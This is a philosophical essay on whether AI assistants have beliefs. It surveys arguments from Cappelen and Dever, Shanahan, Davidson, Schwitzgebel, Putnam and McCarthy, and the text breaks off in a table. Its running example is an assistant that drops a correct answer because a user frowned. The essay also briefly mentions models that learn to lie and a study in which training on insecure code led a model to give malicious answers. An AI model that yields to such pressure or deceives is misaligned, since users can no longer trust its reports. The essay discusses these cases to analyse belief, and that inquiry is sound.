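In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that it is a mistake to start from theories of belief. A biologist studies frogs by finding some and examining them, without first needing a theory of what makes something a frog. Likewise, we find out whether someone speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her, even though linguists still disagree about what a language is. Cappelen and Dever want to study ChatGPT in the same way, and they conclude that it is a full cognitive agent with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans.

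Their argument begins with an observation: ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They then add a series of links between mental capacities. The ones that lead to belief are:

1. If something can be counted on to get many different questions about a subject right, it has knowledge of that subject.
2. Anything that knows things also believes them.

This argument adds a reason for the first premise of the knowledge argument. Cappelen and Dever treat correct answers as evidence of knowledge, not as what knowledge consists in, just as finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is evidence that he is the murderer. Jones could be innocent, but that bare possibility gives us no reason to doubt his guilt. Philosophers can likewise imagine machines that answer perfectly and understand nothing, but Cappelen and Dever don't think this threatens their argument unless someone identifies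 what those machines lack and shows that ChatGPT lacks it too.

The inference from performance to belief depends on what "answers" means. If answering a question includes understanding it and meaning what one says, then little more is needed to infer knowledge, but sceptics will deny that anyone has observed ChatGPT doing this. If answering only means producing a correct sentence in reply, everyone can observe it, but inferring knowledge takes more argument, since a talking dictionary could produce correct sentences too.

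One of Cappelen and Dever's two replies is that knowledge explains the success. If Claude names the capital of Spain without knowing it, the correct answer looks like a fluke, and we would have no reason to ask it another geography question. A rival explanation is that the model learned from text written by people who knew the answers. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes arguments of this type, which use facts about how developers train a model to weaken the inference from its behaviour to a mental capacity. Such an explanation doesn't by itself exclude knowledge, since school explains why a child gives the right capital and the child still knows it. But it does mean that a correct answer without knowledge would not be a fluke.

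The other reply is for people who doubt the opening observation. Its premise is that humans are extremely good at detecting minds. Cappelen and Dever put our accuracy well over 99%, since we hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine. They add that a great many people, after long use, judge that language models say and believe things. Together these judgements are strong evidence that the models do, and we should accept it unless something outweighs it.

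However, that record of success comes from a world in which nearly everything that held a conversation was human, so it may not carry over to AI systems. Cappelen and Dever reply that people don't seem to detect minds just by recognising human beings, because we readily ascribe thoughts to fictional creatures with very different bodies. They also think that ELIZA does little to undermine that record. In a well-known transcript, a company vice-president who didn't know he was typing to ELIZA lost patience after four replies. Weizenbaum, who watched people use the program, was more alarmed.

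The second premise also has a problem. If people are good detectors, the survey by Chen and colleagues suggests that they may be detecting knowledge without belief in language models. Cappelen and Dever would then have to use the link from knowledge to belief to correct the judgements they trust.

They have a better reply to critics who point to mistakes. Children give irrelevant answers and adults hold on to beliefs against the evidence, yet both have minds. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a model's failure at some tasks humans can do shows that it lacks a capacity only if the capacity is all or nothing. But if correct answers are evidence of belief, strange failures must be some evidence against it. The assistant's "eight" makes it less likely that a settled belief produced the "six", though it doesn't show that the assistant had no beliefs.

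Cappelen and Dever also offer a model of how ChatGPT forms beliefs. It believes something because it is inclined to say it, and training gave it that inclination. Its words need not express an earlier state. On this model, the assistant in the library example believed "six", and then believed "eight" as soon as it was inclined to say "eight". This answer is clear, but it doesn't allow for saying one thing while thinking another, or for a guess like Sloan's. Cappelen and Dever present it as a toy model of one way to form beliefs. As a general account, it would change the ordinary notion considerably.

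### Truth as the standard of correctness

Hofweber and colleagues hold that whether a representation is a belief depends on what it is supposed to do. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, even if the belief helps their confidence in the kitchen, while someone who only imagines it has not. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, which is why philosophers call truth the standard of correctness for belief. An inner state that represents the world is therefore not a belief if nothing is wrong with it when it is false.

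Hofweber and colleagues use this standard to distinguish between models. A model that has only been through pre-training has the job of matching its training text. Suppose a library used to close at six and now closes at eight, but most web pages still give the old time. A state that leads the model to predict "six" is doing its job perfectly, even though it is false. Even a detailed inner model of the world would serve to predict the text, and a simple but false one might do that better. They therefore conclude that models at this stage generally have no beliefs.

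Later training can change the function of a model's states. When people rate a model's replies and reward the truthful ones, the states that produce those replies gain a second function, which is to produce true replies, and a state that leads to "six" now counts as an error. Hofweber and colleagues think that such models may well have beliefs. They say the same of models connected to their surroundings by a camera, and of models whose developers chose the training text because it was true. Text that merely happens to be mostly true isn't enough. Cappelen and Dever, by contrast, argue that ordinary training text already gives ChatGPT the aim of truth, because millions of people wrote it intending to say true things.

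Hofweber and colleagues raise a difficulty for their own proposal: raters can reward only what they believe to be true. The library case adds a second difficulty, because if raters also preferred replies that agreed with them, then whatever made the assistant say "eight" was also serving a function it acquired in training. Training for truthfulness gives some of a model's states the right standard for belief, but we can't tell from that training which state produced a particular answer.

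### Credence from next-word probabilities

Beliefs also vary in strength, and Hofweber and colleagues propose to measure this with the kind of ratio that gave 0.75 for the library. For any statement p, they ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and compare the total probability of replies that amount to yes, as(p), with that of replies that amount to no, ds(p):

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Hofweber and colleagues leave evasive replies out of their measure of confidence. They also leave out hedged replies such as "probably", which Keeling and Street found hard to place. If the measure included hedges, we couldn't use it to ask whether a speaker's hedges match their confidence.

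Nothing in the formula makes a model consistent. Suppose its credence that the library closes at six is 0.75 and its credence that it doesn't is 0.45 (the numbers are invented). These add up to 1.2, but by the rules of probability they should add up to 1. To explain what is wrong with that, Hofweber and colleagues use a standard argument about accuracy. The Brier score measures how far credences are from the truth by squaring each error and adding the squares, so a lower score is better:

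| Credences in "six" and "not six" | Score if it closes at six | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.865 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

The second pair adds up to 1 and is closer to the truth whatever the library's hours are. For any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth in every case. So anything that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of coherence apply to models trained for truthfulness, even if those models often violate them, as people do. The norms don't apply to models that are only pre-trained, which are trained to match text that is full of contradictions.

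They don't apply norms for changing beliefs over time, because they find it unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. But responding to evidence is a large part of what people mean by believing something. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state isn't a belief unless its owner can change it in the face of strong counter-evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation, although their weights stay fixed. For example, Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and it was 99.9% confident that a marble from the bag was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence fell to zero. An assistant seems to respond to evidence in the same way when it changes the schedule after reading new opening hours on the library's website, but not when it changes the schedule because someone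 frowned.

The truth requirement preserves the ordinary notion of belief, since people already use it to distinguish believing from imagining. The condition about training is less familiar. Two developers could train identical networks on the same accurate text, one choosing it for its accuracy and the other for its low price. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, the first network may have beliefs and the second may not, although both give the same answers and compute them in the same way. Ordinary speakers go by what a thing says and does, so they would probably treat the two networks alike.

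The formula for credence departs further from the ordinary notion. Suppose the assistant now answers yes to "eight" with a probability of 0.9 and no with 0.1, but leaves the visit at a quarter past five and the reminder at five. The formula gives it a credence of 0.9 in "eight", regardless of the schedule. If a friend did this, we would look at the reminder and question whether she really thought it was eight. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that they measure "revealed belief", which shows up in answers to questions, and that their method would fail for a model that had learned to lie. They doubt that anyone can yet make sense of what a model believes apart from the text it produces.

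## Keeping the ordinary notion and withholding it from AI systems

Viktor can also leave the meaning of "belief" alone and say that, by ordinary standards, the assistant believed nothing. His "no" could mean that the ordinary notion excludes the assistant, which would make Ines's claim false. It could also mean that the notion is undefined for the assistant, in which case neither her claim nor his denial is true. Before 2006, the concept of a planet clearly excluded the Moon but was undefined for Eris. Some of the best-known arguments for saying no support only the claim that the notion is undefined.

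### The system only predicts text

A common argument starts from what developers first train a language model to do:

1. All a language model does is predict which tokens are likely to come next.
2. Nothing that only predicts tokens is sensitive to whether the sentences it produces are true.
3. Without that sensitivity, a thing has no beliefs.
4. So a language model has no beliefs.

Shanahan argued in 2022 for withholding the ordinary notion of belief from the bare model. He compares three prompts: "The first person to walk on the Moon was", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" and "Twinkle twinkle". For a reader, the first has a continuation that is true of the real world, the second has one that is true in a novel, and the third is only a nursery rhyme. The model does the same thing with all three prompts by producing likely words.

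The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues made a similar argument in 2021, calling a language model a "stochastic parrot". *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) replies to both arguments by rejecting the second premise. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to choose her investments. Similarly, keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text. If a story in the training data has someone arrive at the library at half past six, a model that represents the library as closing at six can better predict that the door will be locked.

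A training goal therefore doesn't determine how a system reaches it. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, and it learned to represent the board. But Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that prediction always produces beliefs. In evolutionary models, a creature sometimes does better to learn about its surroundings before acting and sometimes does better not to, depending on the conditions. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether a language model has beliefs is largely an empirical question, even though the probes they tested failed to find a reliable sign of truth.

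Their reply also leaves open whether a model keeps track of the library's hours or only of what people usually write about them. Later training adds another possibility, because Shanahan says that once developers have trained a model on people's ratings, a prompt is in effect a request for the likely words that users and raters would most approve of. That description fits the assistant's answer of "eight" fairly well. But the investor example applies here too, since a system may need to represent the real closing time to win approval from raters who look it up.

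If the text-prediction argument were sound, language models would have no beliefs. But its second premise is unproven, so the argument gives Viktor a reason to investigate what the network represents, not to assume the answer beforehand.

### Life in a shared world

Shanahan has another argument, about the whole system that a user deals with:

1. Nothing has beliefs about the world we share unless it can revise them appropriately in the light of evidence from that world.
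2. A simple question-answering program built on a language model can't do this.
3. So it has no beliefs about that world, in the full sense of the word.

The first premise doesn't require evidence for every belief. Bob can believe that Burundi lies south of Rwanda without having been to either country. But he can look things up, ask people who know, go and see, and argue with his friends, and Shanahan thinks Bob needs these abilities for anything he says to express a belief. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, finds versions of a related claim, that thinking requires sensing, in Aristotle, Aquinas and Hume.

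Adding a camera or a body doesn't automatically meet the condition. A system that describes pictures may say "dog" because it has detected a kennel, which often appears in pictures with dogs. Shanahan also discusses SayCan, a 2022 robot that could clear up a spill. Its language model scored how useful each possible action would be, such as finding a sponge, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to score how feasible each action was at that moment. The robot then took the action with the highest combined score. Shanahan still advised caution, because the model had learned language from text alone and the robot used very little language.

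When Shanahan says that language models do not literally have beliefs, he means that it isn't always appropriate to use "belief" about what a model says, even where it would be appropriate if a person had said the same thing. He clarified this in 2024, rejecting many readers' interpretation that a mere text predictor can never believe anything. We ordinarily use the word to make sense of embodied creatures that change what they do when they find something out. Caution gradually becomes less necessary as developers make a system more like those creatures by adding images, then tools for fetching web pages or running code, and finally a body, either a robot or an avatar in a simulated world.

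As of late 2026, the leading assistants take in images and use tools. Language models also control some robots, but the assistants most people use have no body.

Coding agents already change both their code and what they report when a test fails, which is close to Shanahan's example of looking into a pot to see whether it is full. The second premise was about simple programs like BOT, and it is false of systems like coding agents.

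Someone who still wants to exclude AI systems could make the first premise more demanding. Shanahan points out that people learn language by doing things together, and that a common evolutionary heritage underlies what they expect of one another. These are good reasons to be careful with machines. If a friend says the library closes at six, we don't expect a frown to make her say eight, and we can easily come to expect the same of an AI assistant. But an observer could learn what to expect from the assistant by watching it, so shared heritage looks more like a source of our confidence about other people than a part of what believing is.

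On Shanahan's own account, then, the ordinary notion of belief has no sharp boundary that excludes all machines. Viktor could reasonably say "it believed that, in a manner of speaking", and he would need fewer such qualifications for a more capable system.

### How philosophers argued about animals

Philosophers have used similar arguments to deny beliefs to animals. One of the most influential came from the philosopher Donald Davidson:

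1. Whatever has beliefs has the concept of belief, so it grasps that what it takes to be true could be false.
2. Only a creature with language can have that concept.
3. Animals other than humans have no language.
4. So they have no beliefs.

Murphy's *Donald Davidson*, a page of teaching notes, illustrates the first premise with a male wasp that tries to mate with a hammer orchid, whose lip resembles a female wasp. It is hard to say that the wasp has made a mistake, because it just does what it does. A man fooled by a plant in this way would have a false belief, and he could discover that it was false.

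Davidson treated surprise as the mark of having the concept of belief. In an example that the blog Notes from the Wired summarises, someone who believes there is a coin in their pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty, while someone without that belief isn't. For the second premise, Davidson relied on what he called triangulation, in which we compare our own responses to an object with another person's and so learn that things are a certain way regardless of how they seem to us.

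Roskies replies in *Davidson on Believers* that "the concept of belief" could mean several things, and that no single meaning makes both of the first two premises true. Having the concept might mean understanding that other people can represent the world wrongly. Most psychologists think children can't understand this until about age four, but two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". On this meaning, the first premise is false.

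The concept might instead require only some grasp that the world can differ from how one took it to be. In that case the second premise is false, because babies have this grasp long before they can talk. In one experiment, five-month-olds watched a researcher put a toy behind a screen and then add another. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys react similarly. Looking time is indirect evidence of surprise, and Roskies mentions unpublished work in which the psychologist Susan Carey questions how researchers have interpreted some of the studies. Still, the argument works only if the concept of belief is demanding in one premise and undemanding in the other.

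Davidson was not trying to settle the matter for machines. In *Rational Animals*, Davidson declines to decide whether their origin is all that keeps computers from being rational. His argument can be adapted to them, however:

1. Whatever has beliefs grasps that they could be false.
2. An AI system only produces the words of someone who grasps this.
3. So an AI system has no beliefs.

Unlike a dog, a chatbot can talk fluently about its own mistakes, and the doubt is whether it recognizes them as mistakes. The assistant's apology is weak evidence that it does, because training can produce polite apologies whether or not the system has registered an error. But Roskies accepts a baby's response to an unexpected result as evidence, and an agent also responds to an unexpected result when it expects a test to pass, sees it fail and looks for the cause. Anyone who accepts the evidence about babies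 needs a reason to reject this evidence about agents. The switch to "eight" wouldn't count as this kind of evidence, because nothing in the world had turned out differently from what the assistant had said.

Stich put forward a different argument about animals in 1979. It concerns what a dog believes when it digs for a bone:

1. To ascribe a belief to something, we have to say what it believes.
2. What someone believes about bones depends on their other beliefs about bones.
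3. A dog lacks most of the beliefs that people have about bones.
4. So none of our sentences about bones correctly states what the dog believes.

As Notes from the Wired explains, a dog wouldn't recognise an unusual bone, such as a whale's, or understand the difference between a real bone and a soy one that tasted the same. Davidson similarly argued that when a dog has chased a cat up a tree, we can't say whether the dog thinks the cat went up the maple or just up the tree.

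Stich's argument leads to a dilemma, because beliefs and desires explain what dogs do as well as they explain what people do. The argument suggests that the notion of belief is undefined for dogs because part of what we need to apply it is missing, which is different from showing that dogs have no beliefs.

Roskies doubts that even human beliefs all have definite content. In the abstract of *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen reject the arguments of both Davidson and Stich. They say that the strongest version over-intellectualises human belief and so sets the standard for animals too high, and they propose a graded notion of belief instead. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) lists four criteria they use, the first being the flexible use of information about the world, and reports that chimpanzees, some dogs, scrub jays and crows have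 beliefs.

The debate over animal belief is a useful precedent because it produced requirements for belief that many human believers don't meet either. We should be equally suspicious when someone cites a mistake that people often make as grounds for denying that a machine has beliefs. Stich's difficulty takes a different form with language models, which can say a great deal about whale bones and soy substitutes. If the things a model says don't fit together, or don't fit what it does, it is unclear whether it has the beliefs that those words usually express.

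*Belief and representation in nonhuman animals* discusses when similar behaviour justifies placing an animal's state in the same psychological category as a person's. With chimpanzees, common ancestry gives us some reason to expect similar states behind similar behaviour. A chatbot behaves like us largely because developers trained it on what we wrote, so its behaviour is weaker evidence of similar states, which further weakens the precedent.

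### Belief without experience

Another ground for denial is that the assistant has no conscious experience. Schwitzgebel gives this argument a more exact form than most. On his account, believing something consists in having three kinds of disposition. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous:

- Her behavioural dispositions include saying so if someone asks her and refusing to wear them.
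- Her cognitive dispositions include drawing conclusions from the belief, such as that a friend who buys a pair has poor taste.
- Her phenomenal dispositions are dispositions to have certain experiences, such as a feeling of revulsion when she sees a pair.

These hold only when other things are equal, since Trina might, for example, keep quiet to spare a friend's feelings. How her brain or mind works underneath doesn't matter, as long as it supports the pattern.

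Schwitzgebel gives three reasons for leaving the inner architecture out, the first of which is an appeal to intuition. Most of us would say that an alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous if it recoils from an advertisement for them, would never buy a pair except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who does, even if its insides are as different from ours as possible. We wouldn't say this of a creature built just like us that had none of those tendencies.

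His second reason is practical. Suppose Jordan would do, feel and infer everything Trina would, but has a different inner structure, and we said he "schmelieves" dungarees are hideous. We would soon want a word for what Jordan and Trina have in common. That word would be more useful than "believes" or "schmelieves", because we could apply it to new acquaintances without knowing what was inside them. Schwitzgebel thinks that what they have in common is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believes" all along.

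The third reason is a reply to philosophers who say that a scientific account of belief must describe its mechanism. Psychologists may one day find the mechanism behind extraversion in humans, but being an extravert would still be a matter of how someone acts and feels. A theory that tied belief to human architecture would rule out aliens and machines as believers before anyone had studied them.

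If Schwitzgebel is right, Viktor can't say that the assistant has no beliefs simply because a neural network isn't a brain. But the phenomenal dispositions give him another argument:

1. To be a full believer is to have the right behavioural, cognitive and phenomenal dispositions.
2. A system with no conscious experience has no phenomenal dispositions.
3. The assistant has no conscious experience.
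4. So the assistant is at best an in-between case of a believer.

Schwitzgebel accepts this conclusion for any system without experience, and uses "belief*" for what such a system could still have. The conclusion is weaker than the usual denial that AI systems have beliefs. It implies that the assistant is like Juliet, the professor who doesn't treat her athletic students in keeping with what she says about them. In both cases, neither "yes" nor "no" is quite the right answer to whether they believe what they say.

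The third premise will probably be disputed for a long time, but the first may be more vulnerable. Schwitzgebel includes experience because we care about what people privately think and feel. If Trina politely praises our new boyfriend's dungarees, we want to know what she is thinking. In his most vivid cases, someone says one thing and inwardly thinks the opposite. A system without experience has no contrary thought to hide. These cases show that having the wrong experiences counts against a belief, but not that having none does. Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree about beings that behave as we do but experience nothing, and he has no strong objection to an account based on behaviour alone.

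Huebner's experiments also suggest that many people don't think belief requires experience, since his participants were as willing to ascribe a belief about arithmetic to a robot as to a human. *Deflating Deflationism* similarly separates belief from consciousness, and recommends more caution about ascribing consciousness to language models than about ascribing beliefs. It treats everyday practice as a good but defeasible reason to ascribe beliefs to them, because we can understand belief without assuming much about its underlying nature.

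How much is missing may also depend on the belief. Finding dungarees hideous involves strong feelings, but believing that a library closes at six involves very little, perhaps a moment's surprise at seeing the lights on at seven. So even on Schwitzgebel's account, a system without experience could come closer to having the belief about the library.

### Who would have the belief?

The last ground for denial is that there may be nothing for the belief to belong to:

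1. A belief belongs to a believer that lasts long enough to form it and act on it, and whose beliefs and desires are reasonably coherent.
2. Nothing in or around an AI system meets this condition.
3. So AI systems contain no believers.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, go through the candidates.

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The function that the architecture and weights define | It behaves very differently in different conversations and doesn't change during any of them |
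| Physical instance | The hardware running the model | One conversation can move between servers, and one server can handle many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware | A user may get it to change character suddenly |
| Thread | A series of virtual instances that take over one conversation from each other | When a different model takes over, it gets the text but not the internal states |
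| Persona | A stable character that the model can adopt, with its own beliefs, values and traits | Many of the characters a model can play are too fleeting to count |

Chalmers chooses the thread, because users seem to deal with one partner throughout a conversation, even if the company switches models along the way. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates and calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he thinks too little connects one run of the network with the next, since the runs share only the transcript and similar weights. Keeling and Street (2026) report his further argument that several models may help produce a single character.

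Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript connects the steps. As the network processes each token, it stores the results of its computations, and the parts of the network called attention heads retrieve some of them when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on

8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions = 64,000 links

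each of which carries 128 numbers. The quantity alone doesn't show that any of this resembles a mental state, but one experiment gives a better reason to think so. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude had written any of the new line, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. At that point the transcript didn't contain the word "rabbit". Something like an intention had carried over from one step to the next without being in the text.

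The same evidence leads Beckmann and Butlin to disagree with Chalmers about conversations that switch models partway through. A new model can't use the old one's stored results, so it reads the transcript from the beginning and computes its own. If it took over after "His hunger", it might aim for a different rhyme. They conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other. If the same model continues on another server, it usually has to recompute the results too, but they come out almost the same.

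Suppose the company had sent the user's objection about the library to a second model. On Chalmers's view, the same partner said "six" and then "eight", so we could ask whether it had changed its mind. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, something else gave the second answer, so whatever said "six" never changed its mind.

Personas also make it harder to tell what a model believes. Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The training seems to have shifted the model's activity in a particular direction and so changed the persona it adopts. Other researchers found that a pattern of activity marking claims as true or false also depends on the persona. A probe that seems to show what the model takes to be true may therefore show only what its current persona takes to be true.

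Because of this evidence, they take two further views seriously. One locates the mind in a persona within a single conversation, and the other in a persona wherever the model adopts it. They allow that there may be no single, clearly correct answer.

The difficulty is therefore that an AI system offers several possible believers, rather than none. A human being normally has one body and one continuous life, so people using the ordinary notion have never had to choose between candidates like these. When whether the system believes something depends on which candidate is meant, the notion is undefined until someone specifies one.

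In the original library case, most of the candidates for the believer coincide. One model took part in one conversation, so the virtual instance and the thread were the same thing, and so was the persona in that conversation if its character stayed the same. Ines can say that this was the thing that believed the library closed at six. She would have more trouble if the two answers had come from separate chats, because there might then be two believers who disagree or one that is inconsistent, and "the assistant believes" is ambiguous between them.

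## Widening the concept so that machines fall under it

People can extend the ordinary notion of belief to cases where it is undefined. In *Robots*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1964) imagined a robot called Oscar and argued that neither the facts nor the rules of English determine whether Oscar is conscious. He concluded that the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". Fifteen years later, the computer scientist John McCarthy worked out rules for ascribing beliefs to much simpler machines, including the thermostat on his wall.

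### Oscar the robot

Putnam's robot Oscar is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being, meaning that the best psychological theory of Oscar uses the same states and laws as the best psychological theory of us, whatever he is made of. Psychological isomorphism doesn't require behaving alike, since two people can obey the same laws and still act differently. Putnam expects such a theory to include belief, along with preference and sensation. He writes that Oscar has "sensations", in quotation marks, and asks whether we may leave the marks out.

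Putnam finds no good argument against calling robots conscious. Some people say that a robot only plays back what its programmer put in, as a record plays music. Putnam replies that a robot could grow up among people and make a joke its programmer had never thought of. Others say that a robot has no character of its own because someone could reprogram it, but a brain operation might change a person's character too. Both arguments rely on robots being artefacts whose makers planned their behaviour. But if we discovered that superintelligent creators had designed us and foreseen everything we say, we wouldn't conclude that we had never been conscious.

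The philosopher Paul Ziff made a cleverer argument in conversation. He said that only living things are conscious, and that we judge whether something is alive by its structure. If a flower in the garden turned out to be full of gears, we would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Putnam thinks judging by structure works for plants because they do so little, but that when something acts like an animal, the way its behaviour is organised matters too. Ziff's test would also count an android made of soft, protoplasm-like material as conscious but not a metal one with the same psychology.

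The arguments in Oscar's favour are no stronger. On one popular view, words like "anger" get their meaning from a rough theory of how people behave, for example that insults tend to make them angry. Oscar fits the same theory, so the words would apply to him in the same sense. Putnam objects that any theory might be false, so if "pain" got its meaning this way, it would make sense to say "I think that I have a severe pain, but I'm not sure". He thinks that people's use of these words to report their own states is also part of what the words mean.

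### Robots that build ROBOTS

Putnam argues against the view that Oscar either is or isn't conscious and we can't find out which. He imagines that robots like Oscar build robots of their own, which he calls ROBOTS. The robots regard ROBOTS as mere machines. A robot philosopher knows exactly how a ROBOT is built and what its psychology is, and can imagine being one. It concludes that ROBOTS may or may not have "sensations", and that no robot will ever know.

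Putnam thinks we can see that the robot philosopher is confused. It already has all the facts about ROBOTS, and it thinks a fact is missing only because the question is grammatical and the possible answers are easy to imagine. He says we are in the same position with Oscar. We understand the sentence "Oscar is conscious", but we also understand "The present King of France is bald", which is neither true nor false because France has no king.

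For Putnam, we have to decide whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community. If we do, we can find out whether a particular robot is conscious the same way we find out whether other people are. He would prefer to extend the concept of consciousness to robots, because excluding the robot Oscar for having hard body parts seems to him as silly as treating people differently because of their skin colour.

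The story of the ROBOTS is less neutral than it looks. Putnam describes robot "sensations" entirely by the part they play in robot psychology, so nothing seems to be missing from the robot philosopher's knowledge. Someone who thinks that human sensations involve more than this will say that robots may have the extra ingredient too. If robots do have it, the robot philosopher has asked a good question.

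The philosopher Rogers Albritton replied in *Mere Robots and Others* that Putnam "is too ready to give robots the vote". He doubted that people have the sort of psychology that a robot could share in Putnam's sense. But he allowed that if such a robot "talked" to us incessantly, we might "helplessly" accept it as one of us, "whatever it amounts to". This is a fair warning about chatbots, which people may come to treat as fellow speakers without anyone having decided that they should.

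### Does the argument carry over to belief?

Putnam's conclusion is about consciousness, but he uses the word broadly to cover thoughts and attitudes as well as feelings. He even says that Oscar's "knowing" may not be knowing until we have made the decision.

We may not need to decide whether Oscar has beliefs. He has a state that does everything in him that belief does in human psychology. If a belief is any state that does this, then Oscar has beliefs, and we would discover this by studying him. The question stays open only for those who, like Schwitzgebel, think belief also requires certain experiences.

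Some of the reasons for caring about beliefs don't depend on experience either. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) considers C3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*. C3PO's reports match what it detects, and it generally does what it says it will do. We would act on what a real robot like that said, just as we do with people, and we would be much worse off if we ignored it.

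The library assistant differs from Oscar, however, because sounding like us doesn't mean it shares our psychology. It gave up "six" because a user frowned, and we would need a special explanation if a friend did that. So Putnam's comparison with skin colour doesn't apply. Viktor can point to a difference in how the assistant's mind works, if it has one, without mentioning what the assistant is made of.

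Even if Ines decided to treat the assistant as a fellow speaker, she would still have to find out whether it believed that the library closes at six, as she would with a friend.

### McCarthy's rules for ascribing beliefs

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, had the practical aim of building programs that could deal with people and other programs. A program that plans trips, for instance, has to work out what a travel agent and the airline's reservation computer each know.

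He asks whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate and, separately, whether it is useful. The ascription is legitimate if it gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps someone understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it.

One of his examples is a computer shared by many people that refuses to run a user's program. Perhaps it believes that the user has just had a turn or has used up his quota. An engineer can test these explanations while knowing little about how the system works. In principle, someone with the full text of the system's program could simulate it instead, but its current state is hard to observe, and the simulation might be a billion times too slow.

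McCarthy thinks that concepts like belief have meaning only within an approximate theory of a system, and can't be defined more precisely than the theory allows. He illustrates this with two ski instructors who disagree about why a student fell. One says the student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees. The other says he had his weight on the wrong ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first was right. Their theory of skiing treats knee bend and weight placement as separate quantities, so they can change one and leave the other alone, without imagining a whole world in which the student bent his knees.

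McCarthy also puts the point in numbers. Suppose a theory says that u depends on x, y and z, with

u = f(x, y, z), f(1, 1, 1) = 3, f(2, 1, 1) = 5

If all three quantities are now 1, the theory implies that u would be 5 if x were 2. In the real world, whatever raised x to 2 might also have raised y to 3, and then u might not be 5.

We can treat the library assistant in the same way. "If it had believed that the library closes at eight, it would have planned a later visit" can be true within a theory that lets us change one belief and keep the assistant's other beliefs and its goals, even if no single change to the network corresponds to changing that belief. So on McCarthy's view, a network that mixes all its information together could still have beliefs, contrary to what Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued.

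### Judging a whole set of beliefs

If we know how a particular machine works, we can write down what it believes in each of its states. McCarthy writes B(s, p) for the claim that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. An assignment like this fits one machine and says nothing about others, and McCarthy thinks it is impossible to write a single one that would fit them all. He therefore gives a "second-order" definition, which states what makes an assignment good:

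β(W, M, B) = B is a good assignment of beliefs to machine M in world W

We can write the sentences that state a machine's beliefs in any language, and the machine needn't contain any sentences. This lets us state the beliefs of dogs and corporations as well as computers.

Several assignments may be good. McCarthy counts a machine as believing only what all the reasonably good ones agree on:

M believes p in state s if B(s, p) is true for every reasonably good B

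He compares this to breaking a code. In theory, two different solutions could both turn a coded message into sensible text, but this almost never happens unless the message is very short.

He proposes seven criteria for a good assignment:

1. The beliefs include enough of one another's obvious consequences.
2. They change in a reasonable way and not too quickly. New beliefs should follow from old ones, or come from observation or from what someone tells the machine.
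3. They are as consistent as possible, although both people and machines may sometimes have inconsistent beliefs.
4. Some of them express goals, and the machine mostly does what it believes will achieve those goals.
5. If the machine asserts something, it believes it, unless it has a goal that involves lying.
6. Where necessary, the machine has beliefs about itself, for example that it doesn't know how to fly to Boston.
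7. There are no more beliefs than we need to account for what the machine does and how its inner state changes. A stone that does nothing therefore has none.

### The thermostat

The thermostat in McCarthy's example has three states:

| Temperature | What the thermostat does | What it believes |
|---|---|---|
| A degree or more below the setting | Turns the heat on | The room is too cold |
| Within a degree of the setting | Leaves the heat as it is | The room is OK |
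| A degree or more above the setting | Turns the heat off | The room is too hot |

McCarthy also gives the thermostat one goal, that the room should be OK. This assignment fits his criteria well, because the beliefs are consistent, they come from observation, and the thermostat acts on them to achieve its goal. But several criteria don't apply, because the thermostat doesn't reason, assert anything or have beliefs about itself. It also has no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy adds that it needn't understand the concept of "too cold", since those words belong to our language.

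A slightly richer assignment would give the thermostat one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. McCarthy isn't sure which assignment is better, though the richer one would help if the thermometer might be faulty. The two needn't conflict, since the belief that the room is too cold follows from the beliefs that it is at 17 degrees and should be at 20.

McCarthy admits that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and that he ascribes them partly to provoke people. But he also reports that when it was once too hot upstairs in his house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken, and the cause turned out to be a stuck valve. Asking what each thermostat believed was a convenient way to ask where the fault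 might be.

### Whose ideas set the standard?

The criteria have more to work on in the library case. The interpretationist's three explanations of the switch to "eight" correspond to three assignments:

| Assignment | Belief before the objection | Belief after it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| It changed its mind | Closes at six | Closes at eight | The belief changes without any evidence |
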